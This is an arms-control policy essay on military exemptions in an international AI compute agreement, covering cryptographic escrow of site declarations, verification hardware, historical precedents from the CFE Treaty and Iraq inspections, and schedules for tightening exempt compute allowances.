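Managed access requires the Verifier to know where the site is, and some armies will want to keep that secret too. In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2019) designed a way for a state to declare every site at the outset and reveal the sites one at a time. They had North Korea in mind. The United States wanted a complete list of North Korea's nuclear sites, but North Korea didn't want to hand over a list that could be used for targeting if the talks collapsed.

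The seal is a cryptographic commitment made with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a code, typically of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly recover the text from its code or find two texts with the same code. When the state produces its list years later, the Verifier runs it through the same function, and if the state has changed even one digit, the codes won't match.

A single code for the whole list would force the state to reveal everything or nothing. Philippe and colleagues instead use a Merkle tree, a standard structure in cryptography. With four sites it works like this:

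1. The state hashes the entry for each site separately, which gives four codes.
2. It joins the codes for sites 1 and 2 and hashes the result, and does the same for sites 3 and 4.
3. It joins those two codes and hashes them into a single top code, which it gives to the Verifier.
4. To reveal site 4 later, it hands over that entry, the code for site 3 and the joint code for sites 1 and 2. The Verifier recomputes the top code and checks that it matches.

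The Verifier learns nothing about the other three sites except that the state can no longer change what it wrote about them.

The state adds a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise the Verifier could guess the entry by hashing "10,000 H100-equivalents" with every location in the country until a code matched. The state also adds a random number supplied by the Verifier, which proves that it hashed the entry after receiving that number. An entry can have layers, so that the state reveals a site's location first and its contents only just before an inspection.

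The tree is most useful because it covers the whole map. For North Korea, Philippe and colleagues used a grid of 151,200 points roughly a mile apart. They expected only 100 to 200 sites, and each remaining point gets a sealed entry recording that nothing is there. If American intelligence suspected a valley, the United States could name the coordinates and North Korea would have to open the entry for them. If the entry showed a listed site, inspectors would visit it in due course; otherwise, they would make a special inspection right away. A state that expects such challenges has good reason to list every site from the start.

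The hypothetical state could seal its exempt sites in the same way. If the state covers ten million square kilometres, a grid of one-kilometre squares needs a tree with 24 levels. Opening one square would take 24 codes, less than a kilobyte of data. On the first day, the state would announce that it had five exempt sites with 50,000 H100-equivalents in total, and hand over the top code. Each year the Verifier would pick one of the five, the state would reveal where it was, and inspectors would count the chips there under managed access.

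The number of challenges needs a limit. The Verifier learns from each answer whether a particular square contains an exempt site, so with unlimited challenges it could challenge every suspicious building in the country and soon have a full list of exempt sites. Challenges also have a drawback for the Verifier, since they show the other side where its spies have been looking.

Sealing the entries also doesn't prove that they add up to 50,000 or less. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) addresses the equivalent problem for warheads with zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing the facts behind it. A state could use one to prove that the chip numbers in its sealed entries add up to no more than the cap. The proof wouldn't show that the state had entered the true numbers.

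To keep the list current, the state could seal a new one every quarter, sign it, and include the code of the previous one. It then couldn't later replace any earlier list, even an embarrassing one. The codes may weaken with age. Researchers have found two documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older hash function, though people had expected this for years. Philippe and colleagues suggest that each side choose a function it trusts and combine the two, so that the seal holds as long as either function does. If doubts arose later, the state could reseal its records with newer functions.

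None of this ensures that the entries are true, and Harack and colleagues warned that a false one may stand until someone opens it. Suppose one of the five sites actually holds 30,000 H100-equivalents instead of 10,000. If the Verifier opens one entry at random at the end of each year, it has a 20% chance of picking that site the first year and might not reach it for five years. The site could finish the yardstick run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about 386 days.

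Letting the state decide the order would be worse, because it would presumably leave the false entry until last. Philippe and colleagues concede that North Korea might want to choose the order and start with sites that outsiders already know about. Public random numbers could take the decision away from both sides. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025) from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, proposes this for missile silos. A state would seal a declaration of which silos were empty, a public random number generator would select some of them, and satellites would check that they were empty. An AI version would also need inspectors, because satellites can't see inside a data centre the way they can see into an open silo. Opening the entries sooner would also give the state less time to benefit from a lie.

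### Chips in sealed containers

Harack and colleagues suggest using sealed shipping containers for a state that never wants to reveal a site's location, though they call the idea "highly speculative". Both sides would inspect the hardware before the Prover took the container to the secret site. A continuous data link would then report whether the seal was intact and whether the chips inside were following the rules.

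The link could reveal the container's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a container answers a message within two milliseconds, it can't be more than 200 kilometres from the sender. The Prover could add a delay or route the traffic through relays, but the equipment would have to allow this without letting the Prover fake the answers. A radio link would be worse, since a rival could search for the transmitter.

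After the secret container left, nobody from the Verifier's side would be near it, and it would have no guards that the Verifier trusts. The Prover would have years to attack the seal in private, and could practise on copies first. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a 2026 working draft, expresses doubt that, without physical guards, engineers will soon be able to guarantee detection of tampering by a highly capable state, if they ever can.

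Silence on the link would be hard to interpret too. The cable may have broken, or the Prover may be opening the container. Armies also tend to stop transmitting when they expect an attack, so the reports might stop in a crisis, when losing them would alarm the Verifier most.

The containers would probably suit small exemptions best. Each holds 100 H100-equivalents, so one of the invented state's exempt sites would need 100 containers, which, with their power and cooling, would not be easy to hide from satellites.

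### Confirming that secret work obeyed a rule

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar difficulty in checking whether an object is a real warhead, because a detailed measurement would reveal its design. In a paper for a review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the UK government (2010) described an information barrier it had been developing with Norway since 2007. The device takes the sensitive measurement, compares it with criteria set in advance, and displays only a pass or a fail.

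An exempt AI site would need a way to do the same for computing jobs. Harack and colleagues propose special verification hardware in data centres and a separate data centre that both sides have inspected and trust to run confidential checks. Getting two rivals to trust the same chips is difficult. The 2026 draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system meant to avoid this problem.

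The method starts with network taps, simple devices that copy the traffic on the cables between a data centre's machines. A tap hashes what it copies, signs the hash and sends only the hash to the Verifier, while the Prover keeps the traffic. Later, the Verifier picks some hashes at random and asks the Prover for the data behind them. The Prover feeds that data into computers inside its own facility that have no connection to the outside. These computers confirm that the data matches the hashes and test it against the agreed rule, and the Verifier receives an answer in a format both sides agreed beforehand. At an exempt site, the answer might be only whether the sampled work belonged to a training run above 10²⁶ FLOP.

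Each side would build some of the closed computers, and the computers would repeat each other's calculations. Neither side would have to trust the other's chips, because a false result from one computer would conflict with the results from the others. If zero-knowledge proofs become practical for work on this scale, they could replace the closed computers.

A fairly small random sample can reveal cheating if the records are complete. If 1% of the records came from forbidden work, a random sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. A single detection would expose a state that needs to keep its cheating secret, so the Verifier needs far fewer checks than it would to stop every violation. However, work that never crosses a tapped cable would leave no record, so the draft proposes extra defences, such as accounting for the hardware's resources and wiping its memory.

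Under the draft's targets, the equipment would cost less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For 10,000 H100s at about $30,000 each, 1% would be $3 million. Another target is to install the equipment on existing chips within weeks or months, using parts already on the market.

All of this is still only a design. The draft invites criticism so that people can find flaws before anyone builds a version to attack in a laboratory, and it describes its account of possible attacks as under-developed. It doesn't work out how to protect the devices during manufacture, shipping and installation, or settle how much of the traffic the taps should be able to interpret. The simplest taps would be the hardest to hack, but they couldn't detect where one file ends and the next begins, so the Verifier would have to rely on the Prover's labels or ask for long stretches of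 traffic.

Another open question is what to do when a code doesn't match. The cause could be cheating, a software error or a cosmic ray that flipped a bit. The checks won't deter cheating if the Prover can blame every mismatch on a fault, but an agreement that treats every fault as a violation won't last. The two sides would need a procedure for investigating mismatches in stages, with the Prover revealing more at each stage. At an exempt site, the later stages might require the Prover to reveal the work that the exemption was meant to protect.

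The draft also assumes close physical security. Someone has to monitor who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, sensors have to detect hidden radio or sound signals, and inspectors have to examine samples of the equipment. An army that has closed a whole base to foreigners is unlikely to accept these measures. It is more promising to try the taps on the air force job that uses 5,000 H100-equivalents in a commercial data centre, because the inspectors are already in the building.

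## How exemptions are misused and how misuse shows

A state can misuse an exemption without hiding any chips. It can take sites and organisations that the Verifier already knows about and claim that the exemption covers more of their work than it was meant to.

One way to misuse an exemption is to call civilian work military. Suppose the largest AI company in the invented state wins an air force contract for 10,000 exempt H100-equivalents and trains its next commercial model on them. The misuse would show if the company released a model that its declared chips couldn't have trained in the time available. A rule that models must pass the usual tests before leaving an exempt site would stop the company from selling an untested one. The cap on total exempt compute also helps, because the company would be using a fifth of the 50,000 H100-equivalents that the army and the intelligence agencies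 have to share, and they would probably object.

Covered work can also move to an exempt site once the agreement is running. The signs might be a job in an open data centre ending early and power use at an exempt site rising a few weeks later. If 4,000 chips moved with the job, the gate records would show that number leaving one building and arriving at another, and an exempt site that already held its full 10,000 would be over its limit. But if the exempt site had idle chips, the job could move without any hardware. The Verifier couldn't tell from the power reading alone whether the army had taken over a commercial job or was doing more of its own work.

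A limit on the size of each site may tempt a state to split one large computing job across several sites. New high-capacity cables between exempt sites would be a sign of this, and so would monthly power use that rises and falls together at those sites. The cap on the total across all exempt sites limits what the state can gain. The agreement can also count sites that work on the same job as one site, as the MIRI draft does with clusters of chips.

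A state can also enlarge an exempt site. It might build a hall next to the exempt one, move the fence to enclose both and describe the result as the same site. Satellite images would show the construction, but the Verifier could object only if the agreement recorded where the fence used to be. The two sides should survey the boundary before the site is closed to inspectors, require notice of any change and apply the ordinary checks to everything outside the boundary.

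These signs are useful only if the state doesn't hide them. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties, using a database from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University. All seven bans on concealment in the database came from treaties between two states. An agreement between the United States and China could include a ban that applies only to the outside of exempt sites. The army could then cover its racks when inspectors visit, but it wouldn't be allowed to hide construction from satellites.

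### The Soviet coastal defence units

The Soviet Union claimed an exemption for thousands of weapons because of the units they belonged to. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited the tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons that 22 states could keep between the Atlantic and the Urals. When the states signed it on 19 November 1990, they also exchanged figures on what they held. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, the Soviet Union left out more than 6,000 items belonging to its naval infantry, coastal defence forces, Strategic Rocket Forces, civil defence and a few other organisations.

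Three army divisions had moved to the navy's forces along with their equipment. In February 1991 the Soviet Union corrected its figures and accepted that some of the disputed items counted, but it still excluded almost 5,500. The Soviet government's *Statement by the Government of the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1991) gives the numbers for three of the four organisations still in dispute:

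| Units | Tanks | Armoured combat vehicles | Artillery pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coastal defence | 813 | 972 | 846 |
| Naval infantry | 120 | 753 | 234 |
| Strategic Rocket Forces | none | 1,701 | none |

These 5,439 items equaled about 8.5% of the weapons in the same categories that the Soviet Union had declared in the treaty area. The invented state's 5% allowance is similar in scale.

The Soviet defence minister, Dmitriy Yazov, argued that the equipment might belong in a future treaty on naval forces. The American negotiator, James Woolsey, told him that the United States would accept this "over my dead body", which became the title of the Federation of American Scientists' history of the dispute, *Over my dead body!*. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet position. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the American administration would not send the treaty to Congress until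 Moscow met its obligations.

The Americans had also suspected a much larger deception, in which the Soviet figures might be wrong by 20,000 to 40,000 items. But the Soviet Union had moved about 77,000 items out of the treaty area between 1988 and 1990, before it signed, and its foreign minister had described the transfers in a letter. In January 1991 American intelligence cut its estimate of the discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000. If the West had made the treaty depend on the larger accusation, Moscow could have disproved it and perhaps also discredited the objection to the coastal units, even though that problem was real and appeared in the Soviet Union's own paperwork.

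In May 1991, President Gorbachev sent General Moiseyev, the chief of the General Staff, to Washington with orders "not to come home without this problem being resolved", according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia Balks on the CFE, Threatening Regional Security*. At a conference in Vienna on 14 June, the Soviet Union settled the dispute by making a legally binding statement outside the treaty, which the other signatories accepted, so neither side had to abandon its reading of the text.

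The coastal and naval units kept their equipment, but only up to the numbers in the table. In return, the Soviet Union promised to remove an equal amount from its forces in the treaty area within 40 months, on top of the cuts already required. That came to 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. Some of the terms were lenient. For 753 of the armoured vehicles, the Soviet Union only had to replace the seats on one side with ammunition racks, which turned them into a type that the treaty didn't limit.

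The Strategic Rocket Forces got a true exemption. Their 1,701 armoured personnel carriers did not count toward the treaty's limits, partly because American officials worried about the security of Soviet nuclear materials if the country became unstable. But the forces could not increase that number or have any other type of weapon that the treaty limited.

The clause meant to prevent another such dispute is the most useful one for an AI agreement. Under it, all land-based equipment of the listed types would count "irrespective of assignment" unless the treaty or an associated document specifically exempted it. An AI agreement could count every AI chip on a state's territory, whoever owns or operates it, unless a named exemption applies. Suppose the invented state transferred 30,000 chips to its coast guard and claimed that they fell outside the agreement. A settlement like the Soviet one would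 let the coast guard keep them but reduce the allowance for everyone else from 50,000 to 20,000.

In Hansard (1991), a British minister said the agreement would ensure that the Soviet Union complied with the limits in practice. It helped that the Soviet Union was losing power and that Western governments could still refuse to ratify the treaty, which wasn't yet in force. Those governments also discovered the problem immediately because the signatories exchanged figures on the day they signed. States negotiating over AI should exchange full lists of exemptions before ratifying, while refusing to ratify still has relatively minor consequences.

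### Iraq's sensitive and presidential sites

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and its longer-range missiles. Inspectors from the IAEA and a new UN Special Commission, UNSCOM, had the right to go anywhere. In June 1996, Iraq barred them from several sites. The Council demanded access on 12 June, and Iraq barred the inspectors again the next day. The Council condemned the refusal (United Nations, *Security Council Condemns Iraq's Failure to Comply with Demand*, 1996).

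UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekeus, then went to Baghdad, where Iraq promised immediate access to every site. In return, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, he set up separate procedures for "sensitive sites" to take account of Iraq's security concerns. These procedures normally let in only four inspectors. But Iraq decided which sites were sensitive, and less than a month later it blocked another team, *The Independent* reported. Iraqi officials later blamed the summer's problems on confusion and misunderstandings.

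By December 1997 Iraq had sorted its sites into five categories and completely closed one of them, "presidential and sovereign sites". Richard Butler, who had replaced Ekeus, went to Baghdad the next month to find out what the category covered. According to his report, the United Nations' *Letter dated 22 January 1998 from the Executive Chairman* (1998), the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, told him that there were eight presidential sites, each including everything inside its walls, and that the headquarters of government ministries were also off limits.

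Aziz would not provide a map because Iraq's enemies could use it to choose targets. He also wanted UNSCOM to stop using an American U-2 spy plane, which he said served American purposes, and he had opinions about the inspectors' national and ethnic origins. These fears had some basis. Coe and Vaynman describe how American intelligence had penetrated earlier inspection teams. In December 1998 the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

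Butler had good reasons for suspicion as well. Until 1995, Iraq had falsely denied having an offensive biological weapons programme. It had also declared 260 litres of the nerve agent VX when it had made at least 3.9 tonnes, about fifteen times as much. Iraqi staff sometimes went through a site ahead of the inspectors, possibly to remove evidence. Butler suggested giving special treatment only to the buildings where the president lived and worked, and applying the sensitive-site rules to the surrounding warehouses and offices. Aziz proposed putting off the whole question until April.

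Nobody outside Iraq knew how big the eight sites were. According to The Independent's *Saddam's palaces no larger than the Queen's*, a British military source claimed that one palace covered nearly 25 square kilometres. The UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, sent a small team that measured all eight sites in four days with two hand-held satellite positioning sets. *Letter dated 27 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) gives their combined area as about 31.5 square kilometres, almost a third of it artificial lakes. The largest site covered 17.8 square kilometres, so the British figure was about 40% too high even if it referred to that site. In the United Nations' *Press Briefing by Head of Technical Team's Mission* (1998), the team's leader said that the survey had ended a "non-constructive ambiguity".

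Annan and Aziz signed a memorandum on 23 February 1998, which Annan sent to the Council in *Letter dated 25 February 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998). Special procedures would apply inside the eight surveyed perimeters, and the existing UNSCOM rules everywhere else, including the ministries. Senior diplomats would accompany the inspectors as observers. *Letter dated 9 March 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) set out the detailed rules, which let UNSCOM and the IAEA choose when to enter.

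The first visits took place between 26 March and 2 April. *Letter dated 15 April 1998 from the Secretary-General* (Annan, 1998) includes reports by both the diplomats and the inspectors. About 70 inspectors briefly visited roughly 1,000 buildings. They found nothing forbidden, but they weren't conducting a search, and Iraq had had more than a month to prepare. Most buildings were nearly empty. Iraq said it had cleared them in case of a military strike, which was plausible, but a state with something to hide might have said the same.

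The visits also showed that site boundaries may need correcting after they are drawn. The inspectors and the Iraqis had to correct the perimeters of four of the eight sites. UNSCOM then asked for 24 hours' notice of any future change, but Iraq refused to put this in writing because it would imply that inspectors could keep coming back. The memorandum provided for "initial and subsequent entries", which Iraq understood to mean visits for a limited period and UNSCOM understood to mean lasting access. An AI agreement should state how long the right to inspect an exempt site lasts, and should include from the start a duty to report boundary changes. It should also draw the boundary around the data hall rather than the whole base, because that leaves much less to argue about.

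In November 2002, Security Council resolution 1441 ended the special procedures for presidential sites by giving inspectors the same access to them as to any other site. Four months later the United States led an invasion of Iraq, and the invading forces found no stockpiles of the forbidden weapons. American officials had wrongly read Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt, though its earlier lies made that reading reasonable.

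An AI agreement could make this mistake less likely by stating in advance what a refusal means. An army that kept inspectors out of a hall might have three days to provide one of the agreed alternatives, and only a second refusal would count as a breach.

### Why states don't ask for challenge inspections

If a Verifier sees signs of misuse, it could demand a challenge inspection of the site. Six of the eight AI proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include such inspections. Their study covers technical feasibility but not whether a government would dare to request one. No government requested a challenge inspection in the first four years of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

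Andersson Sundén and colleagues argue that states don't request challenge inspections when a great power is the violator's patron. They would therefore let unusual computing patterns trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to make an accusation.

The claim about patrons takes up a single clause and comes without cases or figures. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a patron can't veto an inspection alone, because stopping one takes three-quarters of the members of the Executive Council, so it would have to put pressure on the accuser in other ways. States also have reasons to keep quiet when the suspect has no patron. An accuser may have to reveal how it learned of the violation, and if inspectors find nothing, it looks foolish or malicious.

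Experience in the nuclear field suggests that the need to make an accusation is a large part of what discourages investigations of suspect sites. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, notes that the IAEA investigates such sites much more often under its Additional Protocols, which set a much lower political bar for visits. This supports automatic triggers whether or not Andersson Sundén and colleagues are right about patrons.

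In an agreement between only the United States and China, patrons would hardly matter, since each country is powerful enough to accuse the other. The greater danger might be a series of retaliatory challenges. Patrons would matter more in a wider agreement, for example if a smaller country held exempt chips on behalf of an ally.

Automatic triggers can produce false accusations too. Suppose the Verifier reads the power meters at the invented state's five exempt sites every month, and 1% of readings are wrongly above the limit. With 60 readings a year, there is a 45% chance of at least one false alarm. If an inspection also required a discrepancy in that month's gate records, and those records had the same error rate but erred independently of the meters, the chance would fall to about 0.6%. But the Verifier would catch real breaches more slowly. If each check detects a breach 80% of the time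 in a given month, both detect it only 64% of the time, and about one breach in eight would remain undetected after two months.

The states could also make challenge inspections routine. If each side had four a year and normally used them all, a request would no longer amount to an accusation, and the Verifier could include a suspicious site without revealing which of the four it suspected. The host would still need some right to refuse. During the talks on the coastal units, Soviet negotiators reserved the right to turn inspectors away in exceptional cases involving national security, but they agreed that systematic refusal would break their promise of effective verification. An AI agreement could allow one refusal a year. After a second, the site that refused could lose its exemption until inspectors had counted its chips.

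## Writing a schedule that tightens the exemptions

Exemptions that never shrink would permanently allow secret computing. Harack and colleagues suggest tightening the limits gradually but give no schedule, so a negotiator would have to put one together from proposals for related problems.

Suppose the hypothetical state with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents agrees to cut its exempt allowance from 5% to 0.5% over three years. It begins with five exempt sites of 10,000 each. After one year it opens two of them to the ordinary checks, after two years it opens two more, and after three years it halves the exempt compute at the last one.

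### What can tighten

The schedule can lower the number of exempt sites, the compute allowed at each site, or the total exempt compute. The total has to fall, because a state can evade either of the other two limits by moving chips between sites.

Exemptions can also get shorter. The first ones might last two years and later ones six months, and each would require a new request. The army would then have to decide regularly whether it still needed the secrecy, though a rival would learn more about the army's plans from frequent requests.

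If the state seals information about its sites for later release, the delay before release can get shorter over time. Harack and colleagues would do the same with reports from third-party inspectors. The rival state would receive these reports with shorter and shorter delays until its own inspectors took over the inspections.

Finally, the Verifier can gain the right to make more kinds of checks. Harack and colleagues distinguish checks before, during and after a training run. Checking only afterwards lets a state finish a forbidden run before anyone catches it, but states may prefer the delay, and an agreement that starts this way could later cover the earlier phases. At an exempt site, inspectors might only count the chips in the first year, then add power readings in the second and a pass-or-fail test of finished models in the third. This suits an army that can't give up any of its exempt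 chips, because the Verifier learns more while the allowance stays the same.

Limits built into the hardware are harder to tighten. If an exempt site's chips are wired in small groups to slow training, lowering the limit could require rewiring the building and inspecting it again.

### Who can block the next step

With fixed dates, each cut to the exemptions takes effect on a day written into the agreement, and neither side can block it without breaking the agreement or leaving. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft, calls for 12 months' notice before a state withdraws, so under a similar rule a state couldn't escape a cut due next month by withdrawing. But if a date arrives before anyone has built checks that the military can accept, the military must either expose its secrets or break the agreement. Fixed dates therefore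 work better for reducing the number of exempt chips than for introducing new kinds of checks.

If each step to reduce an exemption needs a vote at a review, the state that benefits from the exemption can usually block that step. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, examine this problem for rules that chips would enforce themselves. They would require all the major powers to approve a change, which protects each of them from abuse but lets the power most willing to take risks decide how strict the rules become.

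The MIRI draft also gives the United States and China a veto, with an exception for emergencies. The head of its technical body can change the training limits at once if waiting would endanger security, but the change lapses after 30 days unless both countries approve it. A similar power could halt large training runs at exempt sites after a sudden advance in algorithms. Using that power to open a secret site would be much harder, because the rival would still know what it had seen after the change lapsed.

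The agreement also needs a rule for what happens when a vote fails. If the allowance stays where it is, the exempt state can prevent any tightening by refusing to agree, but if exemptions expire unless both sides renew them, the Verifier can end them by refusing to renew.

Under Aarne and Petrie's scheme, rules expire, for example after three months, and the chips lock down if nobody approves new ones. A state could therefore pressure the others by refusing to approve new rules. To prevent this, Aarne and Petrie consider letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the old rules. But a single state could secretly extend them for itself while the others moved to stricter ones. In an agreement between two states, a majority means both, so either could still block an extension. A possible compromise is to let the exempt state extend an exemption once, publicly, for 90 days. After that,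 the site would have to accept a chip count and power readings, but not full verification.

A third trigger is proof that a checking technology works. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes one candidate, a security processor sealed in a tamper-proof case with an AI chip. It could confirm that a model was trained with less than a certain amount of compute without revealing the exact figure. An exempt site might have to install these devices once they had passed an agreed test.

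Either side could block this step by disputing the test. The army could claim that the device leaks secrets, and the Verifier could claim that the army knows how to cheat it. To prevent this, the two states could agree in advance that each would have a year to attack the device in a laboratory, and that only a demonstrated flaw would count as a failure. Still, three years may be too short. Harack and colleagues advise assuming that any system has security holes unless it has survived years to decades of extreme scrutiny.

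With matching steps, each side opens a site only when the other does. Either side can block the process by refusing to open its sites, but then the other side opens nothing either. Deciding what counts as a match is difficult. Suppose the invented state's rival has 300,000 H100-equivalents and the same 5% allowance, which gives it 15,000 exempt chips. If each side opened 10,000 exempt chips, the rival would expose two-thirds of its total and the invented state only a fifth. If each opened 40%, the rival would open 6,000 and the invented state 20,000, which seems fairer to the rival, but the invented state's generals may object.

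A promise to negotiate the next step is weaker than any of these triggers. During the disarmament talks of the 1950s, the United States offered the Soviet Union a modest first cut in armed forces with only partial inspection. According to an American statement in the State Department's records, the United States "would be prepared to negotiate" a second stage if the first went well. Either side could have blocked that stage by negotiating slowly.

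A schedule can combine these triggers. Cuts in the number of exempt chips could follow fixed dates and be postponed only if both sides voted for it. New kinds of check could wait until the technology had passed its test, and a simpler check could replace them if it hadn't passed by a certain date. Each side could also suspend its own next step if the other was more than a month late. This rule would let a state use a pretext to delay the whole schedule, but without it, neither army is likely to take the first step.

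### How better algorithms undo the cuts

Cutting the allowance tenfold doesn't make an equivalent training run take ten times as long. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less computation. If they need three times less each year, a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP at the start would take only about 1.9 × 10²⁵ three years later. With the invented state's schedule, the time for such a run would change as follows, at the usual 50% utilisation:

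| Years since the start | Exempt H100-equivalents after the cut | FLOP for an equivalent model | Days needed just before the cut | Days needed just after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 5 × 10²⁶ | – | 231 |
| 1 | 30,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 77 | 129 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 5.6 × 10²⁵ | 43 | 129 |
| 3 | 5,000 | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 43 | 86 |

After three years the state has a tenth of its original allowance but could train an equivalent model in 86 days instead of 231. The schedule is weakest just before the second and third cuts, when training would take only 43 days. Monthly cuts would avoid these low points. If the allowance stayed at 5,000 after the third cut, the training time would fall to about 29 days after the fourth year.

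The general rule is:

time now = time at the start × (allowance at the start ÷ allowance now) ÷ rᵗ

Here r is the factor by which the compute requirement falls each year, and t is the number of years. A tenfold cut over three years keeps pace with the falling requirement only if r is at most about 2.15.

Nobody knows r precisely. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, which makes r about 2.8. Their 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 14 months. These rates have very different consequences for the invented state:

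| Compute requirement halves every | r | Days for an equivalent run after three years | Allowance that would keep it at 231 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 1.8 | 389 | 8,400 |
| 8 months | 2.8 | 102 | 2,200 |
| 5 months | 5.3 | 16 | 340 |

The schedule is stricter than it needs to be at the slow rate, but at the fast rate the state could train an equivalent model in just over two weeks. The estimate comes from language models built between 2012 and 2023, and progress may be faster or slower now. A secret programme might also be unable to use the best methods, especially if companies stopped publishing them.

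The MIRI draft would restrict research on algorithms, as well as the size of training runs, to slow this progress. That would help if states obeyed the restriction, but a state could break it more easily at an exempt site. Aarne and Petrie note that a state with more compute could use it to run AI research assistants that find better algorithms faster. The exempt chips could therefore help a state find algorithms that make the cap on those chips less effective.

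A schedule could set each year's allowance from a new estimate of r, but the two sides would argue about the estimate, since the range above allows anything from 340 to 8,400 H100-equivalents. It seems safer to write fairly steep cuts into the agreement and postpone them only if both sides accept that progress has been slow. An army that mostly runs finished models could manage with a small allowance, because under the earlier assumptions 340 H100-equivalents could produce nearly 15 billion tokens a day from a model with 100 billion parameters.

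If both sides may keep training openly, the more relevant comparison is with the best open models, which will also have improved.

### Zonal inspection

Louis Sohn, a professor of international law at Harvard, suggested a way to open a country gradually without letting its government decide what to show first. The government would divide its territory into zones, and at each stage of disarmament the other side would choose a few for inspection.

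The United States included a schedule of this kind in the disarmament outline it presented in Geneva on 18 April 1962, published as the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Blueprint for the Peace Race* (1962). At the start of each step, each state would declare the total arms and forces in each zone of its territory. It would give their exact locations only after the other side had chosen that zone for inspection. A zone would stay open once inspectors had been there, and every zone would be open by the end of the third and last stage.

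The method ties the amount of inspection to the amount of disarmament. A state that still has most of its weapons reveals only part of its territory, but it can't safely cheat in any zone because it doesn't know which one the other side will pick. American negotiators had already considered partial inspection in the 1950s. The *Department of State Position Paper* allowed for a first agreement that left part of the Soviet Union outside the inspection zones, with provisions to expand the zones later.

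The American Joint Chiefs of Staff criticised the zonal system in a memorandum to Defense Secretary Robert McNamara. They insisted that only unhampered inspection could verify the weapons a country kept, though they knew the Soviets would never like it. The Soviet Union rejected the American draft and refused on-site inspection, according to *No Neutral Men*, an editorial in the student newspaper The Harvard Crimson. The United States had already amended its rules for moving between stages by November 1962, as its letter in the United Nations' *Question of General and Complete Disarmament* (1962) records. The superpowers never tried zonal inspection.

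It fits a list of exempt sites quite well. The invented state would declare five sites and the number of chips at each, and could keep the locations sealed. After the first year, the rival would choose two to open, and a year later it would choose two of the remaining three. If one site secretly held extra chips and the rival didn't know which, the rival would have a 40% chance of opening it in the first round and an 80% chance by the end of the second.

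A schedule for exempt sites differs from Sohn's scheme in two ways. First, his zones covered the whole country, while a list of exempt sites covers only what the state has declared. Second, a state that cheats with chips can finish a forbidden run and then remove the extra chips over several months, rather than having to hide them all before inspectors arrive. Inspectors therefore need to watch the gates throughout, because closing them once the rival has picked a site would be too late.

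Letting the rival choose the site also creates a problem for the army, because a rival with good intelligence would pick the one with the most valuable secrets. Choosing by public random numbers would prevent that and leave the odds of catching a cheat the same. Alternatively, the state could protect one of its five sites from selection. If it was cheating at one of them, it would presumably protect that site, so the Verifier should agree only if it could tolerate the misuse of a whole site.

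### Sudden shifts of power

The 1961 American programme *Freedom From War* required that disarmament "not affect adversely the security of any state". That is hard to guarantee at every step, because when an exempt site opens to verification, the host loses a place to work in secret and the rival may learn things that would help it in a war. Harack and colleagues note that how a deal is phased in has often decided whether it survived, in arms control and in negotiated ends to civil wars.

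Aarne and Petrie have a simple model that can show how a step might go wrong, though they don't apply it to exemptions. Each of two states can keep an AI agreement, which has a value of 1, or break it and start a race. Keeping it is better for a state as long as

U × (1 − d) × w < 1

U is the value of winning the race relative to keeping the agreement, d is the chance that the race ends in a catastrophe for both states, and w is the chance that the first state to break the agreement would win if there were no catastrophe. With the example values of U = 1.5 and d = 10%, the agreement is stable while w is below 74%.

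Suppose w is 65% for both states. Breaking the agreement is then worth about 0.88 to each, so both keep it. The invented state now opens two sites before its rival opens any, and the rival learns enough to raise its w to 80%. Breaking the agreement is now worth 1.08 to the rival, so the deal may collapse. If both had opened sites on the same day, or had opened them one at a time, w might never have risen above 74% for either.

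The same steps can also make the agreement safer. Once a site is open, the other side would notice preparations for a race sooner, which lowers the host's w. So an agreement may be stable at the beginning and end of the schedule but not somewhere in the middle. The result depends heavily on U. If winning were worth twice as much as keeping the agreement, w would have to stay below about 56% for the agreement to be stable. In the model, losing a race is also no better than a catastrophe for everyone. Aarne and Petrie admit that this assumption can make breaking the agreement look less tempting than it is.

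A schedule can use sealed reports to ease the shift. Inspectors could visit a newly opened site at once, but the rival might have to wait a year to read their full report. Later reports could arrive after six months, then three, then immediately. Harack and colleagues think shrinking delays could reduce the fear of a rapid change in power. But the delays have to shorten faster than the time a forbidden run would take. Just before the second cut, the invented state could complete an equivalent run in 43 days, so a report sealed for six months would arrive far too late. Inspectors should be able to report a suspected breach immediately and seal only the rest.

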